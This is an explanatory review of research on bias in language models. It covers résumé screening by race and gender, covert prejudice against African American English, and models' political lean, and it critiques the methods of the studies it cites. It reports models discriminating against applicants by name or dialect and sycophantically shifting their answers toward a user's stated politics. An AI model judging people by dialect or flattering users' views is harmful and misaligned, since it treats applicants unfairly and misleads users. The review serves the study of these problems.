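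Gao and colleagues asked 14 models to answer only "yes" or "no" to whether a candidate should be invited to a phone interview. They tested each model on 24,024 pairs of otherwise identical candidates, one with a distinctively Black name and one with a distinctively white name, and used twice as many pairs to compare men with women.

Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested three embedding models in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*. Like CLIP, these models turn each document into a list of numbers, which software can use to select the résumés that best match a job description.

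In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five models to estimate a salary for each of 2,484 résumés. They made 12 versions of each résumé, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. The table compares the results with those for GPT-3.5's scores.

| Study and models | Task | Gender | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| An and colleagues: GPT-3.5 | Score out of 100 | Women 0.45 points higher | Black men lower, Black women higher |
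| Wilson and Caliskan: three embedding models | Match résumés to a job | Women's names favored in 11% of tests | White names favored in 85% of tests |
| Gao and colleagues: GPT-3.5 | Yes or no | Men 1.9 percentage points ahead | White names 2.1 points ahead |
| Gao and colleagues: models from 2024 on | Yes or no | Women up to 5.8 points ahead, or no gap | Black names up to 3.0 points ahead, or no gap |
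| Keita and colleagues: five models | Salary estimate | Men 1.0% to 2.8% higher | Varies by model |

GPT-3.5 favored white names in Gao and colleagues' test about as much as human employers do. Keita and colleagues cite a field experiment with more than 83,000 job applications, in which distinctively Black names lowered the reply rate by 2.1 percentage points. But GPT-3.5 gave both candidates the same answer in 94% of pairs. It accepted only the white candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black candidate in 443.

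Wilson and Caliskan's percentages are harder to interpret, because they count statistical tests rather than applicants, and a small but significant preference counts as much as a large one. In some comparisons, the models favored the other group over Black men in every test. But the results depended heavily on the choice of names. One set reflected the sizes of the two populations, so the white names were about 5.5 times as common in a large text collection as the Black men's names. Matching the names' frequencies in a different way could reverse which race the models favored in most tests. Shortening the résumés, which makes the name a larger part of the text, increased the number of biased results by 22%.

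Keita and colleagues point out that a name can suggest education, income and citizenship as well as race and gender, so a reaction to "Jamal" is not necessarily a reaction to race alone. The distinction may not matter to an applicant, but it affects what a developer should fix.

### Why the direction changes

The same model can favor different groups in different tasks. GPT-4o mini scored young women's résumés above young men's in Guilbeault and colleagues' experiment, but Keita and colleagues found that it estimated higher salaries for men. GPT-3.5 gave women higher scores in one study but gave men a "yes" more often in another. Turning the scores into yes-or-no decisions with a cutoff of 80 still favored women, so the form of the answer can't fully explain the reversal. The two studies also used different résumés and jobs, and perhaps different versions of GPT-3.5.

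Wording is another cause, and Keita and colleagues measured it directly. In their main experiment, the male and female versions differed in descriptions as well as names. One woman was "understanding" and a "people manager", for example, while her male counterpart was "technical" and a "technical lead". For 300 résumés, the researchers therefore also paired men's names and pronouns with the women's descriptions, and the reverse. This allowed them to split the salary gap into two parts:

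total gap = effect of name, title and pronouns + effect of descriptions

The male-coded descriptions raised the salary estimate in all eight combinations of four models and two recruiter roles. A male name, title and pronouns raised it in three of the four models when the prompt described an ordinary recruiter, but in only one when it described a senior expert with fairness training. Where the effect of name, title and pronouns was detectable, it made up about a third to three fifths of the gap. So part of the gap in the table above comes from how the résumés described people, and real résumés may also describe men and women differently.

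The prompt also affects which groups a model favors. In *Do Large Language Models Discriminate in Hiring Decisions*, An, Acquaye and colleagues (2024) asked models to write emails telling applicants whether they had been hired. Overall, men with white names had the highest acceptance rate and men with Hispanic names the lowest, but the ranking of the groups changed with the prompt template. Keita and colleagues also describe a 2025 study by Karvonen and Marks, in which instructions to avoid bias stopped working once the prompt included realistic details about the employer or job. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favor of Black and female candidates.

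Preference training could explain why many newer models favor groups that employers have historically disadvantaged. A model may learn a preference for white men's names in pretraining, and later training that rewards answers considered fair may reverse that preference. In *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025) found slight preferences for women and non-white candidates. They suggest this explanation but acknowledge that the cause is unclear. Gao and colleagues also favor it, because OpenAI's models went from a pro-white gap in 2023 to a pro-Black gap in 2024 and no detectable gap in 2026.

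That evidence is thin. Gao and colleagues tested only one model from 2023, and newer models differ in size and training data as well as in preference training. Of two Llama models that Meta released four months apart in 2024, the smaller favored Black names by 3.0 points and the larger showed no significant gap. GPT-3.5 already favored women when it gave scores, so a preference for women predates 2024. Testing the same model before and after preference training would be more convincing.

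If preference training is the cause, it may work best on tasks that clearly look like tests of fairness, such as a yes-or-no decision about a candidate with a distinctively Black name. Older biases might persist in tasks where this is less obvious, such as estimating a salary, writing a short story or making a judgment based on dialect.

### Equal averages and unequal treatment

A model can also treat individuals arbitrarily without favoring any group. Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, had four models write nearly a million summaries of résumés under different names. The factual sentences stayed largely the same, and average length and tone didn't differ meaningfully between groups. But the sentence that assessed the candidate's fit for the job sometimes changed with the name, and these changes affected the decisions of a model that read the summaries. The changes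 helped and hurt each group about equally, so an audit of group averages would detect little of this, even though an applicant could lose an interview because of a name.

Adding a name to a résumé can change its rating by the same amount for every group, and comparing only named résumés would miss this effect. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared named résumés with identical ones that had no name. It reports that one Gemini model rated an underqualified candidate lower when a name was added, whether the name suggested a Black, Hispanic or white person. A Claude model rated a well-qualified candidate higher with either a man's or a woman's name.

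### Newer models

The story experiment tested five models from 2023, so its ratios describe an earlier generation. Shieh and colleagues published their stories and code, so others can repeat the test on current models. Guilbeault and colleagues' résumés come from a 2024 model. Keita and colleagues' November 2026 paper also tested mostly older models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini. It shows the salary gap in those models but doesn't establish that the gap persists in the latest ones.

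Gao and colleagues tested résumé screening on models released as late as April 2026. None of the models released since 2024 significantly favored white or male names, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini showed no detectable gap by race or gender. The older finding that models prefer white candidates therefore doesn't hold for newer models on this task. The test covered only entry-level jobs, and the researchers turned off the GPT-5 models' step-by-step reasoning, which employers might leave on.

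It is less clear whether newer models still penalize Black men. VoxDev's *AI in hiring*, a summary of the published version of An, Huang and colleagues' study, reports this penalty for leading models and lists five the researchers tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Gao and colleagues tested all four combinations of race and gender but report the two traits separately. A model could favor Black candidates on average and still rate Black men below white men, if it favored Black women over white women by a larger margin.

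*Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found no such interaction when six open models played job seekers and rated their interest in job advertisements from 1 to 10. When the advertisements contained subtly exclusionary language, Black women and Black men had almost the same average ratings, 6.80 and 6.78, which were the lowest of the four racial groups. But rating interest in an advertisement differs from deciding whom to hire, and the studies above show that the task can greatly change the result.

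## Dialect: how models judge African American English

The résumé experiments used names to suggest an applicant's race, but grammar and spelling can suggest it too. African American English (AAE), also called African American Language, has its own consistent rules. For example, the "be" in "they be feelin" marks something that happens regularly. A model that rates a writer lower because of such features shows covert bias, which is bias in response to an indirect cue, rather than overt bias, which appears when the prompt names the group.

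### The same message in two dialects

Sociolinguists study reactions to dialect with matched-guise tests, in which people hear recordings in two dialects or languages and describe the speakers. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted the method to language models and called it matched-guise probing. One of their African American English texts reads "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream cus they ...", and the standard American English version reads "I am so happy when I wake up from a bad dream because they ...".

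The researchers put each version into prompts such as "a person who says [text] tends to be" and recorded how probable the model considered various adjectives as the next word. For each adjective, they calculated

score = average over all pairs of log(probability after AAE text ÷ probability after standard text)

If a model gives "lazy" a probability of 0.2% after the AAE version and 0.1% after the standard one, the ratio is 2 and its logarithm is positive. A positive average means the model associates the word more with AAE.

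The test only works if both versions mean the same thing. Each of the 2,019 pairs contains an AAE tweet and a standard version that a person wrote. Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, used a model to score how similar in meaning pairs from this dataset are. The pairs averaged 0.92, compared with 0.41 for unrelated texts. The main results also include 2,000 unmatched tweets in each dialect, which can differ in topic as well. Hofmann and colleagues report consistent results for the matched and unmatched tweets.

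### Old stereotypes and hypothetical trials

The study covered 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The adjectives came from a series of studies, begun in 1933, in which Americans chose words from a list to describe ethnic groups. The three older model families (GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5) all associated the same five words most strongly with AAE: "dirty", "stupid", "rude", "ignorant" and "lazy". GPT-4's list was similar and included "suspicious" and "aggressive". But when the prompt named Black people instead of quoting AAE, GPT-4's top five words were all positive, including "intelligent" and "brilliant".

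According to the abstract, the covert stereotypes are more negative than any recorded in experiments with people. However, the people in those studies answered an open question about African Americans, while the models responded to dialect. A fairer comparison would show people the same tweets that the models saw.

The researchers then replaced the adjectives with 84 occupations. On average, an occupation was roughly 4.5% less probable after AAE text, and the occupations that the models associated with AAE tended to be less prestigious. The dialect scores explained about 19% of the variation in prestige. An earlier version of the paper, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), reports this share for each model family. It was 29% for GPT-2 but 2% for GPT-3.5, which is not statistically significant. The researchers couldn't run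 this test on GPT-4. The finding about prestige therefore depends on models that were already old in 2024.

In the last experiments, the models judged defendants in imaginary trials. The only evidence was one of the texts, which had nothing to do with a crime.

| Outcome | AAE text | Standard text |
|---|---|---|
| Convicted of an unspecified crime | 68.7% | 62.1% |
| Sentenced to death rather than life for murder | 27.7% | 22.8% |

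The researchers inferred each verdict from which of two words was more probable, after correcting for each word's probability without any text. The overall rates are therefore a poor measure of how often a model would convict anyone. The differences of 6.6 and 4.9 points between the dialects are more informative, because the same correction was applied to both.

Hofmann and colleagues found that each of the eight AAE features they examined, such as "finna" for something about to happen, evoked the stereotypes by itself. Texts with more of these features evoked them more strongly. They also tested Appalachian English and noisy text, and found that neither a general bias against dialects nor a bias against unusual spelling could fully account for the stereotypes.

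### Why covert bias survived training

Larger models predicted AAE text more accurately and showed less overt prejudice against Black people, but their covert prejudice was stronger. The study doesn't establish why, but one possibility is that a model has to recognize a dialect before it can apply a stereotype about its speakers, and larger models are better at recognizing it.

To study preference training, Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which had none, with GPT-3.5. They rated the words that each model associated most strongly with Black people (overt associations) or with AAE (covert associations) on a scale from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). GPT-3.5's overt associations averaged 1.05, much more favorable than GPT-3's. Its covert associations averaged −1.03, compared with −1.15 for GPT-3, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap between overt and covert bias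 therefore widened because only the overt associations clearly improved. The comparison covers one pair of models, which may also differ in other ways, and nine prompts are too few to rule out a small covert improvement.

The researchers' explanation is that developers correct the racism they know about. Filters remove openly racist text, and preference training discourages openly racist answers. But the usual preference data contain no examples that would teach a model to treat speakers of AAE and standard English equally. Models can also learn from parodies of AAE on the web, and some data filters remove a disproportionate share of text in the dialect.

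Preference training could add bias because it often relies on a reward model, which is trained to predict people's judgments. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) found that reward models predicted human preferences about 4% less accurately for AAE texts than for standard English ones, and often scored AAE lower. Yang's results were less consistent. Reward models scored isolated words found only in AAE higher than those found only in standard English, but they often penalized AAE in full reasoning problems, depending on the task and the model.

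### Rating two tweets side by side

Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, used the same 2,019 pairs to test whether the format of the question matters. Three models, Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini, rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence, stupidity, politeness and rudeness. They rated the tweets either singly or with both versions in one prompt. The measure was

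d = average difference between the two versions' scores ÷ standard deviation of those differences

By convention, a d of 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If the differences follow a bell curve, a d of 0.6 means that one version scores higher in about 73% of pairs.

When the models rated tweets one at a time, they favored the standard version on nearly every trait. The effect size (d) was between 0.59 and 0.69 for articulation and below 0.2 for determination. When the models rated the two versions side by side, DeepSeek's effect sizes were 52% larger on average, and the number of traits with a d above 0.5 rose from 8 to 11. The other two models' gaps also grew for most traits. The table shows some average side-by-side scores, with the standard version first and the AAE version second.

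| Trait | Llama 3.1 8B | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articulation | 3.84 / 3.03 | 3.31 / 1.83 | 3.51 / 2.87 |
| Intelligence | 3.01 / 2.61 | 2.89 / 2.30 | 3.13 / 2.82 |
| Laziness | 1.43 / 1.72 | 2.12 / 3.02 | 1.76 / 2.14 |
| Determination | 3.01 / 2.79 | 3.03 / 3.00 | 3.48 / 3.20 |
| Incoherence | 1.93 / 3.14 | 1.84 / 3.24 | 2.80 / 2.22 |

GPT-4o mini's incoherence scores favor AAE. This contradicts the paper's description of the model, so the published table may contain an error.

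The "amplification" in the title means that the same model's gap is wider when it compares tweets than when it rates them singly. Kondapally and colleagues had predicted this because comparison makes small differences more noticeable. Matched pairs probably produce an unusually large effect, since the tweets in each pair differ in little besides dialect.

The increase was not consistent across Llama versions. Two other versions also favored standard English, but their side-by-side gaps were smaller than Llama 3.1's when the prompt didn't name the dialects. Llama 3.1's increase is also uncertain because the two formats cover different sets of tweets. The model refused to rate about 40% of the tweets individually but only 11% of the pairs.

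### Naming the dialect

In another version of the test, the prompt stated which dialect each tweet was in. When models rated tweets one at a time, the label made little difference, though the gaps for Llama and DeepSeek were somewhat smaller with it. When they compared tweets side by side, the label widened the gaps for DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini. The published prompt for this comparison puts the standard English tweet first. If the researchers never switched the order, position could account for part of the gap.

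Kondapally and colleagues present this as contrary to Hofmann and colleagues' earlier finding that models show less bias when the cue is explicit. But the earlier study named a race without showing a tweet, while the newer one named a dialect and also showed the tweet. Both results can be right if preference training has reduced the bias models show when a prompt uses the word "Black" but not when it names a dialect.

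Research on German supports this reading. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on Wikipedia articles in seven dialects, including Bavarian and Low German. Each prompt described two writers, either by quoting the same passage in dialect and in standard German or by stating how each person writes. The models then chose, for example, which writer should apply for work as a psychiatrist and which as a farmworker. When the prompts gave only the passages, GPT-5 Mini assigned the dialect writer the job requiring less education in over 95% of its decisions.

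Naming the dialect usually produced more bias than quoting it. In the decision task, 52 of the 60 comparisons across models and traits showed a significant difference, and naming produced the stronger bias in 88% of those 52. As with AAE, larger models were more biased than smaller ones from the same family.

Bui and colleagues shuffled the order of the writers, so position can't explain their results. They also garbled about half the words in the standard passages. For every trait except friendliness, the models showed more bias against dialect than against garbled text. But the prompts always asked the models to choose between two writers, so the study can't show how large the bias would be if they judged each writer alone.

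### What this means for ranking applicants

Suppose two applicants are equally qualified, and a model takes 0.2 points off the score of the one who writes in AAE. If the employer interviews everyone who scores at least 3, the deduction changes the outcome only for AAE writers who would otherwise have scored between 3 and 3.2. If the employer interviews only the higher scorer of the two, the AAE writer never gets the interview. Putting both applications in one prompt may also increase the deduction.

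Real applicants differ in experience and skills as well as dialect, so the effect on most rankings would be smaller than in this example. Still, scoring applications separately against a fixed standard seems safer than asking a model to compare them, although it doesn't eliminate the bias.

### Attempts at repair

The simplest remedy that Kondapally and colleagues tried was to tell Llama 3.1 that people can express the same meaning in different dialects and that dialect should not influence its ratings. This reduced some gaps, sometimes more than further training did, but the results depended on the wording and varied between runs. The paper is also inconsistent about how much the instruction helped in side-by-side comparisons.

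The other remedy, counterfactual fairness fine-tuning, trains a model to give the same answer when only the cue to a person's group changes. The researchers trained Llama to give the AAE versions of tweets the same scores it had given the standard English versions. They chose the standard English scores because these were less negative, and they acknowledge that this makes standard English the reference point.

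When Llama rated tweets one at a time, the training reduced the gap for about half the traits, including laziness and incoherence, but enlarged it for others. The paper lists intelligence and articulation as successes in one place and as failures in another. When Llama compared tweets side by side, the gap grew for 8 of the 12 traits, likely in part because it had trained only on single ratings. The training also made Llama refuse to rate far fewer tweets, so the before and after figures cover different sets of tweets.

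A third method, activation steering, changes a model's internal calculations while it runs and requires no training. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tests whether six open models continue an AAE text in AAE or switch to standard English. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", for example, five of the six preferred "I'm going to stay in my room" to "Imma stay in my room". Steering shifted such preferences more than prompting or fine-tuning did. But the test doesn't measure how models judge the writer, and a model that continues a text in AAE may still rate its writer as lazy.

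### From tweets to decisions

Few employers hire on the basis of a tweet, and no court should decide a case on one. Models in use also receive more information, and a person may review their output. Kondapally and colleagues acknowledge that their ratings don't translate directly into decisions.

In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) used a test somewhat closer to hiring. In early 2026, 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, answered yes-or-no questions about 15 short self-introductions, each written in both dialects. Asked whether the person was hireable, every model answered "yes" less often for the AAE versions, by an average of 31 percentage points. In a separate test with names, Black names raised the share of "yes" answers by 3 points. Törnberg suggests that developers have corrected the bias that is easiest to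 audit, since anyone can swap two names on a résumé.

The 31-point gap probably overstates the effect on a real application. The introductions said almost nothing about qualifications, so the models had little besides dialect to judge. Each prompt also contained ten texts, usually in a mix of both dialects, which may enlarge the gap just as side-by-side rating does. The AAE versions were made by applying a list of grammatical features to standard texts, so they may not resemble what a speaker would write to an employer.

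In *Invisible Filters* (2025), GPT-4o scored anonymized Indian job interview transcripts lower than British ones on all four job-related measures. This task is more realistic but a weaker test of bias, because the Indian and British answers came from different people and the British answers may have been better.

Dialect can also disadvantage users when nobody is judging them. Yang gave models the same math, logic and planning problems in both dialects. Every model family tested, including GPT-5.5, reasoned less accurately when the problem was in AAE. Models normally split unfamiliar spellings into more tokens, but this doesn't seem to be the main cause of the accuracy gap. When nine smaller models received the text one character at a time, the gap narrowed in four and widened in five.

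## Political opinions: whose answers models give, and how the question changes them

A model can also favor one group's political opinions. To find out whose views its answers resemble, researchers ask it questions from opinion surveys, which record how many people in each group chose each answer.

### Measuring the distance to a group's opinions

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs on 1,498 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center's surveys of Americans. They compared the probability each model gave to each option with the answers of the US public and of 60 groups, such as Democrats or people over 65.

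The comparison has to take the order of the options into account. If everyone in a group wants much more spending, a model that wants slightly more is closer to them than a model that wants much less. The researchers therefore used the Wasserstein distance. It measures how much probability has to move, and how many steps along the scale, to turn one set of answers into the other. They then calculated

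similarity = 1 − distance ÷ (number of options − 1)

and averaged it over the questions.

Suppose a model and the members of Group A are asked whether the government should spend more, the same or less on something. The model gives these options probabilities of 80%, 15% and 5%, while 50%, 30% and 20% of Group A choose them. Matching Group A requires moving 15 percentage points one step, from "more" to "the same", and another 15 two steps, from "more" to "less". The distance is 0.15 × 1 + 0.15 × 2 = 0.45, and the similarity is 1 − 0.45 ÷ 2 = 0.775. The table adds a second group and two other models.

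| | More | The same | Less | Similarity to Group A | Similarity to Group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 50% | 30% | 20% | 1 | 0.70 |
| Group B | 20% | 30% | 50% | 0.70 | 1 |
| Model in the example | 80% | 15% | 5% | 0.775 | 0.475 |
| Model that always picks "more" | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Model that picks at random | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.85 | 0.85 |

The random model scores highest with both groups, although its answers favor neither side. A similarity score therefore depends on both which side a model's answers favor and how varied they are.

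### Whose views were nearest in 2023

Models with only pretraining gave answers closest to those of people who were politically moderate, had lower incomes and were Protestant or Catholic. OpenAI's models with preference training gave answers closest to those of people who were liberal, well educated and well paid. The table compares one OpenAI model of each kind.

| Americans who call themselves | davinci (pretraining only) | text-davinci-003 (preference training) | Change |
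|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | −0.111 |
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 | −0.090 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | −0.087 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | −0.053 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 | −0.057 |

The model with preference training, text-davinci-003, was less similar to every group, but the drop was smallest for liberals. A loss of variety probably explains much of the general drop, because the model typically gave one option a probability above 99%. For example, it gave approval of Joe Biden a probability above 99%, whereas real liberals disagree with one another. When Santurkar and colleagues sharpened each group's answers toward the most common one, as a low temperature would, the model matched liberals and moderates well, so it gave their typical opinion but not their range of opinions.

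The lean varied by topic and model. On religion, text-davinci-003's answers were closest to conservatives'. AI21's model with preference training still resembled the models without it, so such training doesn't always move a model toward liberals.

Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues made a similar comparison between countries in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023). They assembled GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,556 questions from two international surveys, and put the questions to a model from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. The model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Its answers were again more concentrated on one option than those of any population. When asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, the model gave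 the economy a probability of 1.35%, while 41% of Americans and 83% of Russians in the surveys chose it.

The amount of preference training had no strong effect on whose opinions this model's answers resembled. That doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier result, because a model's answers could shift from resembling those of moderate Americans to those of liberal Americans and still resemble Americans' answers more than those of people elsewhere. The two companies also trained their models differently.

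### Forced choices and open answers

A multiple-choice survey question pushes a model to pick an option. Developers train models to avoid taking sides on contentious issues, but in Santurkar and colleagues' survey, some of these models declined to answer only 1% to 2% of the time. A model that gives an opinion in this format may not give it when a user asks an open question.

The form of the question also changes which opinion a model gives. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) tested eight open models in 14 languages with the Political Compass Test, an online quiz that scores people from left to right and from libertarian to authoritarian. It sampled 300 combinations of language, instructions, answer format, option order and other features. Most models leaned left and libertarian on average, but their scores depended strongly on the wording of the instructions, the language and the answer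 format. Option order may matter less, since Santurkar and colleagues' results held when they shuffled the options.

Translating a question into another language doesn't necessarily bring a model's answers closer to the views of that language's speakers. When Durmus and colleagues asked their questions in Russian, the answers still resembled American, Canadian and European opinion more than Russian opinion.

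Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report, describes an extreme example of forced choice. Researchers at the studio Convovo asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 races in the 2026 US midterm elections and told them to give one name without hedging. Grok 4.7, from Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI, picked the Republican in 92% of its answers, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol picked the Democrat in 97%. OpenAI objected that the test used its developer interface and doesn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT.

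Users seldom ask models whom or what to vote for. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analyzed a week of conversations and found such requests in about 0.01% of US conversations with Claude. But Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that people were much more likely to ask for help deciding in less prominent contests, such as judicial races and ballot measures. Voters often know little about these contests, so a model's political lean could influence them more there than in a race for Congress.

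People more often use models to write, and newer tests imitate this. *IssueBench* (2025) took 212 political issues and 3,916 templates for writing requests from records of real conversations. It worded each issue in three ways and combined each wording with every template, producing about 2.49 million prompts. It defines issue bias as a consistent tendency to take a particular stance on an issue, so a single one-sided essay is not enough to show bias, because the next request might produce an essay for the other side.

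Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reports a Swedish study that also used writing tasks. Six models wrote about 148,000 texts on 107 issues, and the researchers compared the stances in these texts with those of Sweden's parties. Most models usually took positions near the political middle, and GPT's texts were mostly neutral. Grok was the exception, especially on migration, crime and gender.

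The choice of country affects this result. A text supporting tax-funded health care for everyone would count as left-leaning in the United States but not in Sweden, which already has such a system. If a model wrote the same text in both countries, the text could therefore count as centrist in only one of them.

### Who is asking

Models also tend to agree with views that a user has stated or implied, rather than give a neutral or objective answer. This tendency is called sycophancy. Preference training probably encourages it, because people tend to give higher ratings to answers they agree with.

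Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, tested how much sycophancy toward the person asking affects measurements of political bias. They gave six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the 500 Pew questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ most. In some prompts, the person asking claimed a political identity. For the 30 most partisan questions, they also had the models guess which answer the person wanted to hear.

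| Person asking | Questions where the model was closer to Democrats | Guesses that the person wanted the Democratic answer |
|---|---|---|
| No identity given | 70–77% | 75% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% | 87% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% | 19% |

The models' answers shifted about eight times as far for askers who said they were conservative as for those who said they were progressive, measured by Wasserstein distance. When the asker gave no identity, 94% of the models' descriptions of the likely asker mentioned a researcher, pollster or academic. Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that the models' usual left lean is partly sycophancy toward an assumed left-leaning academic.

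The large shift for conservatives is hard to dispute, but its cause is less certain. The prompt began "As a conservative Republican, I want your view", which a model might treat as a request for a conservative's answer. Part of the shift would then be role-play rather than sycophancy. Models may also predict that people want whichever answer they would have given anyway. The answers also had less room to move left because they already leaned that way. Whatever the explanation, the answers still lean left when users say nothing about themselves.

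### Speaking for a group

Researchers and companies sometimes ask a model to answer as a member of a group, for example to simulate a survey. Santurkar and colleagues tested this with 22 groups by stating the group in an answer to an earlier survey question, describing it in a short biography, or telling the model to pretend to belong to it. Even with the best of the three methods for each question, most models' answers became only modestly more similar to those of the groups. The improvement was often about the same for every group, so groups that a model represented poorly by default were still represented less well than others.

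Naming a group in the prompt can also make a model's answers less accurate. Durmus and colleagues used a survey question about whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable. About 31% of Russians in the survey called it unacceptable and 42% acceptable. When the researchers asked their model how a Russian would answer, it gave "unacceptable" a probability of 73.9% and "acceptable" 0.5%. Its explanation relied on generalizations about traditional Russian family values and Orthodox Christianity. Naming the nationality moved the model away from its usual answer, but toward a stereotype that hid the disagreement among Russians.

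Models also adopt some political personas better than others. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, larger models distinguished political personas more clearly, but most models did not become more authoritarian when the prompt assigned them an authoritarian-left persona. A researcher who used one of those models to simulate the authoritarian left would underestimate how much that group differs from the others.

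### Where the lean comes from

Researchers have suggested several sources for these opinions, including the majority view on the web. This fits the 2023 models that had only pretraining. Their answers resembled those of similar groups of people, even though the models came from different companies. But those models were closest to moderates, so web text alone doesn't explain why later models lean left.

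Another possible source is English-speaking culture. Durmus and colleagues consider this likely for their model, because most of its training text was in English and its raters were mainly North American. But the model's answers also resemble those from some South American countries, which suggests that language is not the whole explanation.

The raters who supply judgments for preference training may also pass on their values. In one group of raters for which OpenAI published figures, most were young people with college degrees and almost nobody was over 65. OpenAI's models likewise resembled young, college-educated people most and people over 65 least, but Santurkar and colleagues caution that the data behind OpenAI's products are not public.

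Developers can also deliberately give a model a political slant, as Musk has said he did with Grok. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* describes political quizzes given to seven chatbots and finds that all except Grok have changed little in response to politics in Washington. In *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, a test for The Washington Post, Schaul (2026) found that Arya gave left-leaning arguments 12 times as often as right-leaning ones, despite being advertised as conservative by the right-wing site Gab. Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but still gave purely left-leaning ones more often. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* suggests that Grok learned from the same data as its rivals, or even from their outputs.

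Grok preferred Republicans in the election test four months later, but the two tests used different questions, so this doesn't prove that a new version had moved right. In the election test, Grok also searched the web. It found a Christian conservative voter guide for 39% of its answers and the site of Turning Point Action, a conservative group, for 23%. These sources could account for part of its preference.

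### How users and journalists rate the slant

Researchers can also ask people whether models' answers seem slanted, rather than comparing the answers with surveys. A team from Stanford and Dartmouth showed models' answers to political questions to a representative sample of 10,000 Americans. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, users overwhelmingly saw a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models. A small change to the prompt made many models more neutral, and more users trusted the result. People preferred neutral answers to answers that matched their own party. These ratings measure perception, so an accurate answer can seem slanted if the facts favor one side.

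In June 2026, Schaul asked newer models questions from that study and judged whether each answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. OpenAI's model gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers. Google's Gemini gave both sides in over 90%. Claude Opus 4.8 gave both sides in 57% and only the left-leaning side in 43%, according to The Decoder.

Schaul limited answers to 30 words, which leaves little room for a second side. Anthropic objected that most people don't use Claude this way. But Gemini had the same limit, so the limit can't fully explain the other models' slant. OpenAI said it couldn't reproduce the results.

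### Tests that developers design themselves

OpenAI got very different results from its own test, described in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025). The test used about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with five versions of each topic, from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 scored each answer from 0 (no bias) to 1, based on five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more than the other, and refusing without good reason. The worst average among four OpenAI models was 0.138, and the two versions of GPT-5 had bias scores about 30% lower than older models. Strongly charged liberal prompts produced more bias than strongly charged conservative ones.

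OpenAI also estimates that under 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. The figure is low partly because most responses have nothing to do with politics. In Anthropic's October analysis, about 5.75% of US conversations with Claude touched on politics or social issues. If ChatGPT's share were similar, its rate among political responses would still be below 0.2%. The gap between this and Schaul's 80% must therefore come mostly from differences in the prompts, the models and the definitions of bias.

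To measure whether a model helps both sides equally, Anthropic wrote 1,350 pairs of prompts that made opposing requests, such as essays for and against a policy (*Measuring political bias in Claude*, 2025). Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether the two responses were similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. The next table shows these results beside the Political Compass scores from Törnberg and Schimmel's study, which run from −2 (furthest left) to 2 (furthest right).

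| Model | Pairs judged even-handed (Anthropic) | Political Compass score (Törnberg and Schimmel) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | 97% (Pro) | −1.23 (Flash) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | −1.18 to −1.10 |
| GPT-5 | 89% | −1.18 to −1.10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | −0.42 |

Llama 4 was nearest the center on the quiz but scored lowest for even-handedness, while the Gemini models were furthest left and most even-handed. The two tests measure different things, since a model can write equally good essays for both sides on request and still choose left-leaning options when it has to pick an answer on a quiz.

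Each company defined bias, wrote the prompts and used its own model as the judge. Anthropic checked its judge against GPT-5, which agreed on 92% of pairs. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the two judges disagreed most about Llama 4 because GPT-5 sometimes accepted polite answers that didn't do what the user had asked. Anthropic ran Claude with its standing instructions, which include directions to be even-handed, but ran GPT-5 and Gemini without any. This also weakens the comparison between companies. Anthropic published its prompts and grading instructions, so others can repeat the test.

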